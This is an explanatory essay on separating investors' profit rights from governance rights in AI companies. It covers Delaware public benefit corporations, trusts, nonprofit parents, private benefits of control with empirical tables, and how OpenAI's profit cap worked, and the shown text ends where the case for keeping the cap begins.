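# Separating profit entitlements from governance rights over advanced AI

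## What does it mean to separate profit from control in an AI company?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise much of their money by selling shares to investors. A share normally carries both a profit entitlement, the right to receive money from the company, and a governance right, the right to make certain decisions or choose who makes them. Separating profit from control means giving these rights to different people, so that investors receive the money while someone else makes the decisions. Two leading American developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have each built some version of this separation into their legal structure.

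The reason to separate profit from control is that AI affects people other than the company's investors. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) point to AI's large externalities, which are costs and benefits for people outside the transaction. Their examples of harm include bad health advice, disinformation, job loss, and weapons of mass destruction. They write that when safety and profit conflict, the prevailing norm in American corporate law favours the shareholders' returns. Investors who choose the board therefore have a say over risks that fall largely on people who own no shares.

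### Shares and directors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, but the company itself owns the models, the contracts and the bank account. A shareholder has a claim to dividends when the directors decide to pay them and to part of what is left if the company closes and pays its debts. The shareholder can also sell the share for whatever a buyer will pay. Each share usually carries one vote as well, so someone with 10% of an ordinary company gets 10% of each dividend and casts 10% of the votes.

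Shareholders use those votes mainly to elect the company's board of directors. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Directors do not have to own shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without a reason. The law textbook on Open Casebook explains that shareholders have no right to run daily operations, contrary to the common belief that they own the business and so run it. Even in an ordinary company, then, investors can vote for directors but have no right to decide whether an AI model goes on sale.

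Directors' legal duties are a second link between money and control. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors of ordinary Delaware companies must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may weigh other people's interests only as a means to that end. If a founder removes investors' votes without changing this duty, the investors can no longer vote on who sits on the board, but the directors must still work for the investors' returns.

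### Ownership as a bundle of rights

The idea that ownership can be divided is much older than AI. Its standard modern statement is A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership", which treats full ownership as a list of separate rights and duties. A Harvard lecture outline from the Ames Foundation begins the list with the rights to possess a thing, to use it, to manage it (to decide who else may use it, and how), to take the income from it, and to hold its capital, which includes the power to consume or destroy it. Honoré also included a prohibition on harmful use. A landlord who lets a house gives up possession and use for a time but keeps the income. A shareholder in an AI company has rights to income and a share of the capital, but manages nothing and uses the model on the same terms as any other customer.

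Some philosophers object to treating property as a divisible bundle of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership*, they hold that property is a substantial relation between a person and a thing, and some add that talk of bundles hides why property matters to a free society. The objection has more force for a house than for a share, because a share consists of whatever rights the law and the company's charter (its founding document) attach to it. Delaware lets a charter give any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, so drafters can assign profits and votes to different people without settling what ownership is, though who ought to hold each right remains a philosophical question.

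In a 1994 article, the American philosopher John Christman divided the bundle of ownership rights into control rights and income rights. Weithman (1995) quotes his definitions in a review also titled *Distributive Justice and the Complex Structure of Ownership*. Control rights are rights to use, possess, manage, alienate, consume and modify an asset. Income rights are rights to transfer goods and gain income from them. Christman argued that only income rights depend on the consent and cooperation of other people. He also argued that control rights protect a person's autonomy, while income rights serve interests in how a society distributes wealth. He concluded that a tax on income does not infringe ownership, because any income right already reflects some policy about distribution.

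Christman wanted owners to keep control and society to decide how the income is distributed. AI companies have tried the reverse, with investors keeping the income and others holding control, so his conclusion does not automatically apply. His reasoning may still help, because he defended control rights on the grounds that people need control over their surroundings to form their own preferences, and a pension fund with 2% of an AI company has little claim of that kind.

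Weithman doubted that income rights and control rights can be cleanly separated. The right to run a business on one's own land looks like an income right because its purpose is to earn money, but also like a control right because it is a way of using the land. AI companies face the same difficulty daily. When a company withholds a model for another three months of testing, it exercises control and also changes what the shares earn. Paying investors "in full" can therefore only mean paying them their whole share of the profit the company actually makes, not of the profit it would have made with investors in charge.

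### Three layers of control

Control also has several parts, and a proposal that sounds sweeping may transfer only one of them. The most familiar is the power to elect directors. Another is the power over company-wide decisions, such as a merger, a sale of the whole business or a change to the charter. *The Delaware Way*, a summary on Delaware's corporate law website, notes that some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval. A third is control of deployment and values, which is the power to decide whether and how to release an AI system, who may use it, and what aims and limits to train into it. In an ordinary company, the executives hold that power under the board's supervision.

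Suppose a charter creates a special class of shares that elects three of five directors, and the founders give those shares to a body with no financial stake. Under the Delaware Code, only that body can remove those three directors without cause. The other shareholders may still vote on a merger, and the executives still make deployment decisions until the new directors overrule them. A majority of directors also may not hold a majority of the votes, because a Delaware charter may give some directors more votes than others. For example, one director with five votes can outvote four colleagues with one vote each.

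A company can give someone power over company-wide decisions without giving them other rights. For example, the holder of a golden share, a special share with a veto over certain acts, can block a sale of the company while the investors still choose its board.

Control over deployment can also be transferred while the other rights stay where they were. Under Delaware law, the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise, so a charter can assign a particular decision to someone else; at OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. A government can similarly restrict particular decisions from outside the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of zoning, where the owner of a historic building may run it as a shop, a home or a hotel, but may not replace it with a skyscraper. She still owns it and collects the rent. The entry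 adds that if public agencies controlled enough of her other decisions, we would start to think of her as a steward for society and of the building as collective property.

The layers partly depend on one another. Anyone with enough votes to amend the charter may be able to undo an arrangement that exists only there. Formal powers can also fail to give their holders real control. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, observes in a piece for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) that investors, founders and large technology firms keep informal control through the money, talent and computing power they supply. He adds that independent overseers may know less about the product than the people who build it.

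### The legal forms

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic use the version in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders elect a PBC's board, as they do in an ordinary company.

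The PBC form thus loosens the directors' duty to investors without changing voting rights. On July 29, 2026, a Delaware court showed how far it loosens that duty in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC, ran short of cash in early 2025, and a committee of its directors approved a financing that would let two lenders raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had to pursue the highest value available, as directors of an ordinary company must when control changes hands. Greco and Guarnera report that the court disagreed, because a duty to pursue price alone contradicts a duty to balance three interests. The court left open whether judges should ask if a PBC board struck a *reasonable* balance, because the stockholders conceded that the directors were disinterested and challenged only the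 search for a better price.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may turn down the highest bidder, but hardly anyone can force them to. Under the Delaware Code, they owe no duty to members of the public based on an interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth $100 billion, $2 million is 0.002% of the stock, so listing makes such a suit far easier to bring. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form does little by itself, since a company can cite the public benefit as a pretext and keep pursuing profit. Weiss, writing for ECGI, doubts that directors need the form, because in an ordinary company they can defend safety spending as good for long-term value, and courts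 will usually defer to them. That seems right for everyday decisions, but it fails for a sale of control, where an ordinary board must seek the best price and a PBC board, after *Drakes Landing*, need not.

A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, so its trustees manage its assets to serve a stated purpose. If those assets include shares that elect directors, as they do for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees choose some or all of the board.

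A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that can appoint the directors of a for-profit company. The company can sell shares and pay investors, while the parent has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to private owners. OpenAI uses a form of this arrangement.

The table compares these designs with some others in their typical form, though actual charters vary. In a dual-class company, different classes of shares carry different numbers of votes.

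| Design | Who gets the money | Who picks the directors | Who decides on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Shareholders, in the same proportion | Executives, under the board |
| Founder-controlled dual-class company | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The founders, through shares with extra votes | Executives, often the founders themselves, under a board the founders choose |
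| Nonprofit parent | Investors, and the nonprofit if it holds shares | The nonprofit's board | Executives, under the board the nonprofit appoints; the nonprofit may also hold a veto |
| Trust that elects directors | Shareholders; the trust's special shares need not pay anything | Trustees for their seats, shareholders for the rest | Executives, under the mixed board |
| Public stake without votes | Private shareholders and a public fund | Private shareholders | Executives, under the private shareholders' board |
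| Private ownership under regulation | Shareholders, after tax | Shareholders | Executives, within limits that a regulator sets |

Most entries in the right-hand column are the same except for the board. Changing who elects the directors affects deployment only indirectly, and only if the new directors are willing to overrule the executives and know enough to do so. A regulator's limits and a nonprofit's veto apply directly to the release. The public stake without votes distributes the gains from AI without changing who has control.

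### Taking control away and giving it to more people

Taking control from investors can give it to a smaller group rather than to the public, though people often speak as if the public gained it. In a dual-class company, for example, the founders might own 15% of the shares, with ten votes per share, while investors own the other 85%, with one vote per share. For every 100 shares, the founders cast 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64%. The investors still receive 85% of the profits but can no longer choose the board.

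Nonprofit parents and trusts are harder to classify. Their members have a duty to a public mission, which extra votes alone do not give founders. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who examined OpenAI and Anthropic as they stood in 2024, concluded that in both models the board answers only to itself, because the people in charge choose their own successors. They contrast this with organisations where a wider group chooses the board, such as employees in a worker cooperative, customers in a credit union or farmers in an agricultural cooperative. For AI companies, they suggest that a government might appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority, or that employees or AI safety organisations might fill some seats.

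A broader body can also gain some control while investors keep all their votes, as when a regulator gets the power to block a release. To tell these transfers apart, it helps to ask who can dismiss the people who decide on deployment, and who can dismiss those who hold that power. This chain ends with the founders if they hold most of the votes, and with the trustees if the board appoints its own members, however public-spirited they are. If an elected government appoints a director, the chain extends indirectly to voters.

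## Can investors be fully paid if they have no say?

The case for separating profit from control rests on a short argument:

1. A company owes its investors a return that matches the risk they took.
2. Money can supply that return.
3. The company owes them nothing else.
4. So nothing the company owes its investors requires it to give them control over decisions that affect everyone.

Premise 3 is false for anyone who has already bought voting shares, because the company sold them votes as well as a share of the profits. The argument works best for new shares without votes, whose buyers know what they are getting, and for existing shares whose holders agree to give up their votes in return for payment.

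Premise 2 has exceptions too. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that the big technology companies that invest in AI startups often want early access to technology and talent, or new markets for their own products, more than a financial return. Dividends can't provide those things, but a licence or a supply contract can, so wanting them is a weak reason for giving anyone votes.

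For investors who do want money, premise 2 combines two claims. The first is that money can supply their return, which is obvious because a return is a sum of money. The second, that investors can count on receiving the money while someone else runs the company, is much less obvious.

### Three meanings of full payment

Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into an AI company. Full payment could mean receiving the sum the company promised her, perhaps $50 million a year. Lenders get this kind of payment without voting for directors.

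It could also mean a market return for the risk, which is the average return she could have expected from another investment just as likely to fail. If nine in ten such ventures lose everything, the tenth has to pay back more than ten times the money invested in it for the bet to be worth making. A market return is an average over possible outcomes, estimated when she buys, so she can get one and still lose the whole $1 billion.

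"Fully paid" could also mean receiving the whole surplus, which is everything left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Ordinary shareholders have a claim on this surplus in proportion to their holdings. If the company came to dominate AI, the surplus could be many times the market return.

Premise 1 is only about a return that matches the risk, so the argument requires only that investors get the market return. If someone would have invested for an expected gain of 15% a year, the company does not underpay her by giving her that expected gain and sending the rest to the public. A profit cap is based on the same idea. A company that sells uncapped nonvoting shares promises more than the market return, because it promises a proportionate share of the surplus, however large.

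### Who decides what the profits are

Economists object that no contract can cover every situation. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that someone must therefore have the right to decide in the situations a contract misses, and they treated this "residual right of control" as the essence of owning an asset. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990. They argued that owners can stop other people from using the asset, which strengthens the owners' position in later bargaining, and that people who expect to bargain from a weak position later will invest less now. Both papers were about who should own the assets that firms and workers use, but their reasoning applies fairly well to small shareholders in a large company.

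Suppose a 2022 contract promised an investor 1% of an AI company's profits. Its drafters could not have settled whether the company should hold back a model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, or how much computing power it should use for testing instead of serving paying customers. The investor's share is fixed at 1%, but its value depends on how other people make these decisions, because they affect the company's profit.

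Courts can close only part of this gap. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) explains that a controller can take value from the other shareholders only where they cannot prove it, since otherwise they would sue. Outright theft is rare, and more often the company slightly overpays a supplier that the controller also owns, in a deal where experts could honestly disagree about the fair price. If an AI company bought computing power worth $20 billion from such a supplier at 3% above the fair price, it would overpay by $600 million, and a judge would struggle to find anything wrong. A controller can also learn of a business opportunity through the company and pursue it through another firm she owns. Economists call gains like these private benefits of control.

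A vote gives a small shareholder some protection, because anyone who wants control has to buy votes. *The effect of voting rights on firm value* cites a 1988 paper by Grossman and Hart for the point that competition between bidders can return much of the hidden income to voting shareholders. Nonvoting shareholders don't get that money unless the charter entitles them to the same price as voting shareholders.

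### A model of the controller's choice

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, worked out how a controller's choices change as her share of the profits shrinks. Their controller holds a fraction *a* of the profits and all of the control. She chooses between two projects, one that pays the shareholders more and one that pays her a larger private benefit. Let *L* be the cash that the second project costs all the shareholders together, and *B* the extra private benefit it brings her. She bears only *a* × *L* of the loss and keeps the whole of *B*, so she picks the worse project whenever

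*B* > *a* × *L*

With a loss of $10 billion, the condition works out as follows.

| Controller's share of profits (*a*) | Her part of the $10 billion loss | Other shareholders' part | She goes ahead if her benefit exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $500 million |
| 0 | nothing | $10 billion | nothing |

A controller with half the profits will accept a loss to shareholders only if her private benefit is at least half that loss. With 5%, she will accept a $10 billion loss to them to gain $501 million. The largest drop in total value she will accept is *B* multiplied by (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *B* is her private benefit and *a* is her share of the profits. That multiplier grows faster than her stake shrinks, from 1 at a 50% stake to 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. In an example from Bebchuk and colleagues, the private benefit equals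 3% of the worse project's value. A controller with 50% rejects the better project only if it is worth less than 3% more, while one with 10% rejects it unless it is worth over 27% more.

The same calculation applies to dividends. A controller who would receive 5% of a payout, but enjoys all the private benefits of running a bigger company, will prefer to keep the money in the company. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore predict that such companies tend to expand and hold back distributions. An AI company can always build another data centre, so its nonvoting shareholders might receive no cash for years unless they sell their shares.

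### A controller with no stake at all

A trustee who owns no shares has *a* = 0. She loses nothing when the company loses $10 billion, so any benefit to her is enough to change her decision. That benefit could be a well-paid job with a supplier, the satisfaction of sparing the public a serious danger, or the satisfaction of making a gesture that does little good. Only her conscience, her legal duties and whoever can dismiss her may restrain her.

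If releasing a model earns $10 billion and does $30 billion of harm to outsiders, a controller who owns 5% of the shares gains $500 million and bears hardly any of the harm. A trustee without shares has no such reason to release the model, which is partly why founders would appoint one. But she also has no financial reason to care whether a delay costs $10 million or $10 billion. If she received 0.01% of the profits, she would lose $1 million in the second case, which might make her more reluctant to order a pointless delay, but unfortunately also a justified one.

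Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that mission guardians with no financial stake may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestments by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently.

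Share prices move for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much of Unilever's fall came from this dispute. Fried and Reiter also found only three companies with guardians of this kind (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), too few to estimate how often such guardians fail. Still, the Ben & Jerry's directors imposed costs on a parent company whose losses they did not share, as the model predicts.

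### Protection without votes

Lenders are the obvious reply to the economists' objection, because they put up money, have no vote and usually get paid. Bebchuk and colleagues think that shareholders under a controller with a small stake are much worse off than lenders. Lenders are paid before any shareholder, and they can demand the whole loan back at once if the company breaks a covenant, which is a promise to do or not do certain things. Interest payments also force cash out of a company whose controller would rather keep it.

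Debt protects lenders less when the borrower may go bankrupt. In the simplest version of the model, a controller who owns all the shares of a company with a 90% chance of insolvency behaves as badly as one who owns 10% of the shares of a sound company. She expects to lose the business, so she has little reason to protect its value. For the same reason, few people would lend to a risky AI startup at an ordinary interest rate, so it has to sell shares.

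Shares can carry some of the protections that lenders have. A dividend preference entitles certain shareholders to a set amount before the others receive anything. A redemption right lets an investor make the company buy back her shares on agreed terms, which helps only if the company has the cash. A charter can also require independent approval of any deal between the company and its controllers. In the earlier example, someone with no interest in the supplier would have to approve the computing contract.

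These terms work where a court can check whether the company kept them, but they work badly for decisions about deployment. Investors could demand a covenant against delaying any model by more than three months, but then they would have taken back the control they were supposed to give up.

Another option is to give investors control only when something goes wrong. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled an entrepreneur who cares about things besides money and an investor who cares only about money. They found that the two can sometimes do best under contingent control, where the entrepreneur decides while the company does well and the investor takes over if an agreed signal turns bad. Bankruptcy works roughly like this for lenders.

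German preference shares apply the idea to shareholders. Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, confirms that a German stock corporation may issue nonvoting shares, up to half of its share capital, if they carry a preference on profits. If the terms require the company to make up missed dividends, holders can vote once it misses the preferred dividend and fails to pay both the arrears and the full new amount the following year. They can vote until the company has paid what it owes. If the terms do not require it to make up missed dividends, holders can vote after a single missed year.

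The German rule protects the promised sum and little else. Suppose an AI company owes its preference shareholders $400 million a year and could earn $12 billion. Its controllers could give up $10 billion of that and still pay the $400 million on time, so the shareholders would never gain voting rights. A more demanding trigger, such as a profit target, would protect more of the investors' money, but it would also give them control when caution had reduced profits. The controllers might delay a dangerous model and miss the target, after which the investors would take over and release it.

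### What votes sell for

The premium buyers pay for control gives some idea of how much controllers take beyond their proportionate share of the profits. If they took nothing extra, other shareholders would lose little by lacking control, and a buyer would pay no more per share for a controlling block than for any other shares. Researchers have measured this premium.

In January 1999, for example, Ofer Brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, the shares traded at 363. Ofer Brothers had paid a 40% premium for 53% of the company, presumably for benefits that the other shareholders would not receive. That premium equaled about 21% of the value of all the company's shares. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries and found that the premium averaged 14% of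 the value of all a company's shares.

Nenova (2003), in *The value of corporate voting rights and control*, compared the prices of shares with different voting rights in the same company, using 661 dual-class companies in 18 countries in 1997. She adjusted for differences in dividends and liquidity, and for the chance of a takeover. She treated her result as a lower bound on what controlling shareholders take.

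The table compares the two methods. Its figures come from the 2002 version of Dyck and Zingales's study, which used 412 sales and reprinted Nenova's early results.

| Country | Value of control from share-class prices (Nenova) | Value of control from block sales (Dyck and Zingales) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 36.4% | 34.5% |
| Italy | 29.4% | 36.9% |
| South Korea | 28.9% | 15.7% |
| France | 28.1% | 1.7% |
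| Brazil | 23.2% | 65.0% |
| Germany | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| United States | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Sweden | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Finland | −5.0% | 2.5% |

The two methods give similar estimates for Germany and the United States but very different ones for France and Brazil. Some of the samples are tiny, with five block sales in France and eleven in Brazil. Dyck and Zingales also found that Nenova's estimates tended to be higher than theirs in countries where few companies had two share classes, and they suspect that those few were not typical. Nenova's estimates also changed between versions of her paper, and the published version puts the value of control in South Korea at close to half of a company's market value.

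Other researchers doubt that the price gap between share classes measures the value of control. Bigelli estimated the average vote value in Italy at 45.58% with a new measure, 20.35% with the standard price difference and 1.30% with Nenova's method. The theoretical paper *The Voting Premium of Stock (2021)* concludes that the gap does not reflect what votes are worth to a large shareholder and can be negative. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the broad contrast between countries such as Mexico and the United States is more reliable because both methods produce it.

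Legal protection explains much of that contrast. Where minority shareholders can sue and expect to win, a controller can take less, so control is worth less to a buyer. Nenova attributes 68% of the variation between countries to the legal environment, investor protection, takeover rules and company charters. Dyck and Zingales likewise found lower premiums where the law protected minority shareholders and courts enforced it. They also found lower premiums where more people read newspapers and companies paid the tax they owed. These last two factors seemed to matter most when they tested everything together, but such conditions tend to occur in the same countries, so their effects are hard to separate.

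Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* explains that a government that taxes a company's profits is in effect a minority shareholder, and one that can afford to investigate. Once the tax office has established what the company earned, the controller has more trouble diverting those earnings. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2007 and found that investor protection still mattered and that the value of control had fallen significantly.

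A figure of about 2% should reassure nonvoting shareholders in American AI companies about self-dealing. But it is based on what people pay for controlling blocks, and they pay for benefits they can enjoy themselves. A trustee who gives up $10 billion to protect the public has no block to sell, so such sacrifices would not appear in these data.

### What investors can count on

Buyers can allow for a controller's behaviour by paying less at the start. If they expect it to cost 10% of the company's value, they can offer $90 for a share that would otherwise be worth $100. Their expected return is then the same as on any other share with similar risk, and the founders who sold the shares bear the cost. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found that a company's value falls as its insiders' share of the votes increasingly exceeds their share of the profits. *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares,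 Pyramids and Cross-ownership* (Bennedsen and Nielsen, 2004) reports the same pattern in more than 4,000 listed companies in Western Europe, with a smaller effect where the law protected investors better. Both results fit the idea that buyers demand a discount, though weaker companies may also be more likely to choose such structures.

Removing votes does not always make shares worth less. Burkart and Lee (2007), in *The One Share - One Vote Debate*, surveyed the theory and concluded that one vote per share is generally not the best rule for companies with many small shareholders. A takeover of such a company can fail because each shareholder holds out for the full value of the bidder's improvements, which leaves the bidder no profit. Dividing votes unequally can ease this problem. Burkart and Lee favour one vote per share where one shareholder already has control.

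Controllers who will need more money later also have a reason to treat investors fairly. Bebchuk and colleagues give the example of the Russian firm Menatep, which was accused of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. When Menatep then bought another oil company, shares in that company's subsidiary fell sharply. AI developers raise money repeatedly, so they have a lot to lose from a similar reputation, at least until their profits can fund their growth. Investors have put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic, knowing that mission guardians could overrule them.

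Investors without votes can therefore secure the promised sum through a contract, as lenders do. They can also get a market return if they know when they buy how much profit the controllers may give up, and if the law limits self-dealing. An investor who paid full price before the company handed control to trustees got no discount for that possible loss, and would have a fair claim to compensation.

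Investors cannot be guaranteed the whole surplus, because anyone who can hold back a model can shrink that surplus. Whether they should object to a shortfall depends on its cause. If the extra $10 billion would have come from a release that did $30 billion of harm to other people, it is hard to see how the company ever owed investors that money. If the trustees gave $10 billion to a cause they liked without warning investors that they might, the investors would have good reason to say they had not been paid.

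## How did OpenAI's profit cap work, and why was it removed?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, but by 2019 its directors believed they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. They set up a company that could take investors' money, and they capped what those investors could receive. The cap was meant to pay investors for their risk and leave the rest to the nonprofit.

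### The 2019 design

OpenAI (2019) described the arrangement when it announced the new company, OpenAI LP:

1. The nonprofit became the parent, and its board controlled the company.
2. Investors put money into the company, and each negotiated a cap in advance. Employees, who also held claims on the profits, had caps too.
3. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected later rounds to have lower multiples.
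4. Any return above the caps went to the nonprofit.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would get the remaining $2 billion.

Investors had no assurance of receiving even the first dollar. They and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of OpenAI's principles, came before their returns. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers added that investors knew that OpenAI might never make a profit and that it could reinvest all its cash in research. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts.

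The nonprofit thus controlled the company and had the last claim on its money. It also held a capped stake, received in exchange for assets it had transferred to the company, but most of what it could gain would come from profits above everyone else's caps. An investor who had reached her cap would gain nothing more from her stake if the company made another $10 billion.

The cap of 100 times the original investment applied only to the first round. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Weiss cites a press rumour that Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment, or $20 billion on its first $1 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

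The order of payment is also uncertain. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes the earliest investors and employees being paid first, then Microsoft, with the nonprofit receiving the excess once the caps were reached. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement only that the excess would go to the nonprofit, so the rest of this order is unconfirmed.

The caps may not have stayed fixed. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times the investment would become 619 times by 2035 and about 9,500 times by 2050.

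Cap increases that fast could have kept the nonprofit from ever receiving the excess. Suppose an investor's stake was worth 50 times her investment when the increases began. It would reach the cap only if its value grew by more than 20% a year, and few large companies grow that fast for decades. If the reports were right, the nonprofit's claim was worth much less than the original announcement suggested, even before OpenAI removed the caps.

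### When does a cap still pay for the risk?

A cap of 100 times the investment sounds generous, but whether it is depends on how likely the investment is to fail. In the simplest case, an investment succeeds with probability *p* after *T* years and otherwise returns nothing. If success pays *M* times the sum invested, the investor receives *p* × *M* on average for each dollar. If she could have earned a return of *r* a year on something equally risky, she needs that average to reach (1 + *r*)^*T*. The break-even multiple is therefore

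*M* = (1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

With *r* at 10%, the formula gives these multiples:

| Chance of success (*p*) | Payment after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 161 | 259 | 673 |
| 5% | 32 | 52 | 135 |
| 10% | 16 | 26 | 67 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 5.2 | 13 |

A first-round investor with a 5% chance of being paid after 10 years needed a payout of about 52 times her investment, so a cap of 100 times was more than high enough. At a 1% chance, she needed about 259 times, and the same cap would have been too low. The chance of success had to be at least 2.6% for a cap of 100 times to be high enough, and at least 13% for Microsoft's rumoured cap of 20 times.

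The formula assumes that every success reaches the cap, which makes caps look more generous than they are. Suppose a startup has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 10 times the investment and a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the average return is 10.9 times the investment. A cap of 100 times reduces it to 1.9 times, below the 2.6 times that an investor needs after 10 years. She would refuse, even though the most likely success, a return of 10 times, is far below the cap. She would need a cap of about 169 times to break even.

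OpenAI set its caps as multiples of the sum invested, not as yearly returns, so the chance of success an investor needs depends on how long she waits. Suppose she requires a 10% yearly return and waits 25 years. Under a fixed cap of 100 times her investment, she needs a 10.8% chance of success to break even. If the cap grows by 10% a year from the day she invests, she needs only a 1% chance, the same as if there were no wait. With growth of 20% a year, she needs about a 0.1% chance. Some growth was therefore a fair correction for long waits, but 20% a year went well beyond that unless investors required a 20% return.

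Even a fairly low cap should have left late investors enough return to compensate for their risk. OpenAI was valued at about $300 billion in April 2025. Someone who invested at that price and expected a 50% chance of success in 10 years needed 5.2 times her money, so the company would have to be worth about $1.6 trillion even if it issued no more shares. A cap of 20 times her investment would not have affected her until the company was worth $6 trillion.

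For the earliest investors, however, removing the cap could be worth a great deal. A stake bought when the company was worth $3 billion would have been worth 100 times its purchase price at a valuation of $300 billion, before dilution from later share issues.

### Weiss's two objections to caps

OpenAI said its caps were meant to distribute most of the value it created to everyone and to give investors and employees less reason to put profit ahead of safety. Weiss thinks caps often fail at the second purpose, because investors can profit in other ways and because a cap changes which risks they will accept.

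His first objection concerns investors who want something besides a financial return. He cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, the units through which large companies invest in startups, in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, although that figure includes other investors' money in the same deals. Microsoft, for instance, licensed OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. A cap on the return from its stake did not limit its earnings from selling products built on OpenAI's models.

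Executives may have other sources of profit. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, held interests, including the fusion startup Helion. Someone who gains from such a contract may want OpenAI to expand quickly whatever happens to the value of its shares.

A cap does have the limits this objection describes, but they are not a good reason to remove it. Without a cap, Microsoft profits from its products and also from any rise in the value of its stake, so it has more reason to favour a risky release. A cap also still mostly serves its first purpose. Profits above a certain level go to a charity whatever Microsoft's motives are, unless Microsoft can take those profits earlier, for example by overcharging OpenAI for computing power.

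Weiss's second objection is that a cap can make investors oppose useful safety spending. He imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, each of whom can veto a new safety feature. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, for an average gain of $5 million. The uncapped owner expects to gain $2.5 million and votes for it.

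The other owner's response depends on his cap. With a cap of $500 million, the cap has no effect and he also expects to gain $2.5 million. With a cap of $5 million, he receives the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public would lead him to agree. With a cap of $50 million, he gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. He therefore expects to lose $2.5 million and votes against a feature that would help both the company and the public.

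The result depends on Weiss's choice of a safety measure that makes the company's value less certain, whereas many safety measures make it more certain. Suppose that without a new safeguard, the startup has a 90% chance of being worth $120 million and a 10% chance of an accident that destroys it. With the safeguard, the startup is certain to be worth $105 million. The uncapped owner's half falls from an average of $54 million to $52.5 million, so she votes against the safeguard. The average payment to an owner with a $50 million cap rises from $45 million to $50 million, so he votes for it.

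A cap near the expected payout makes an investor cautious. Her caution would probably help the public when a company is considering a release that could end in disaster, but it would do harm when the company is considering an expensive research programme that might make its products much safer or might find nothing. In Weiss's example, the capped owner also has a veto. OpenAI's investors had no formal veto over safety decisions, so their reluctance could have affected those decisions only through informal pressure on the board.

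### The case for keeping the cap

The best-known defence of the cap is Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter sent in April to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Oliver Hart, Lucian Bebchuk and Luigi Zingales, who had all studied how controlling shareholders take value from other shareholders, also signed.

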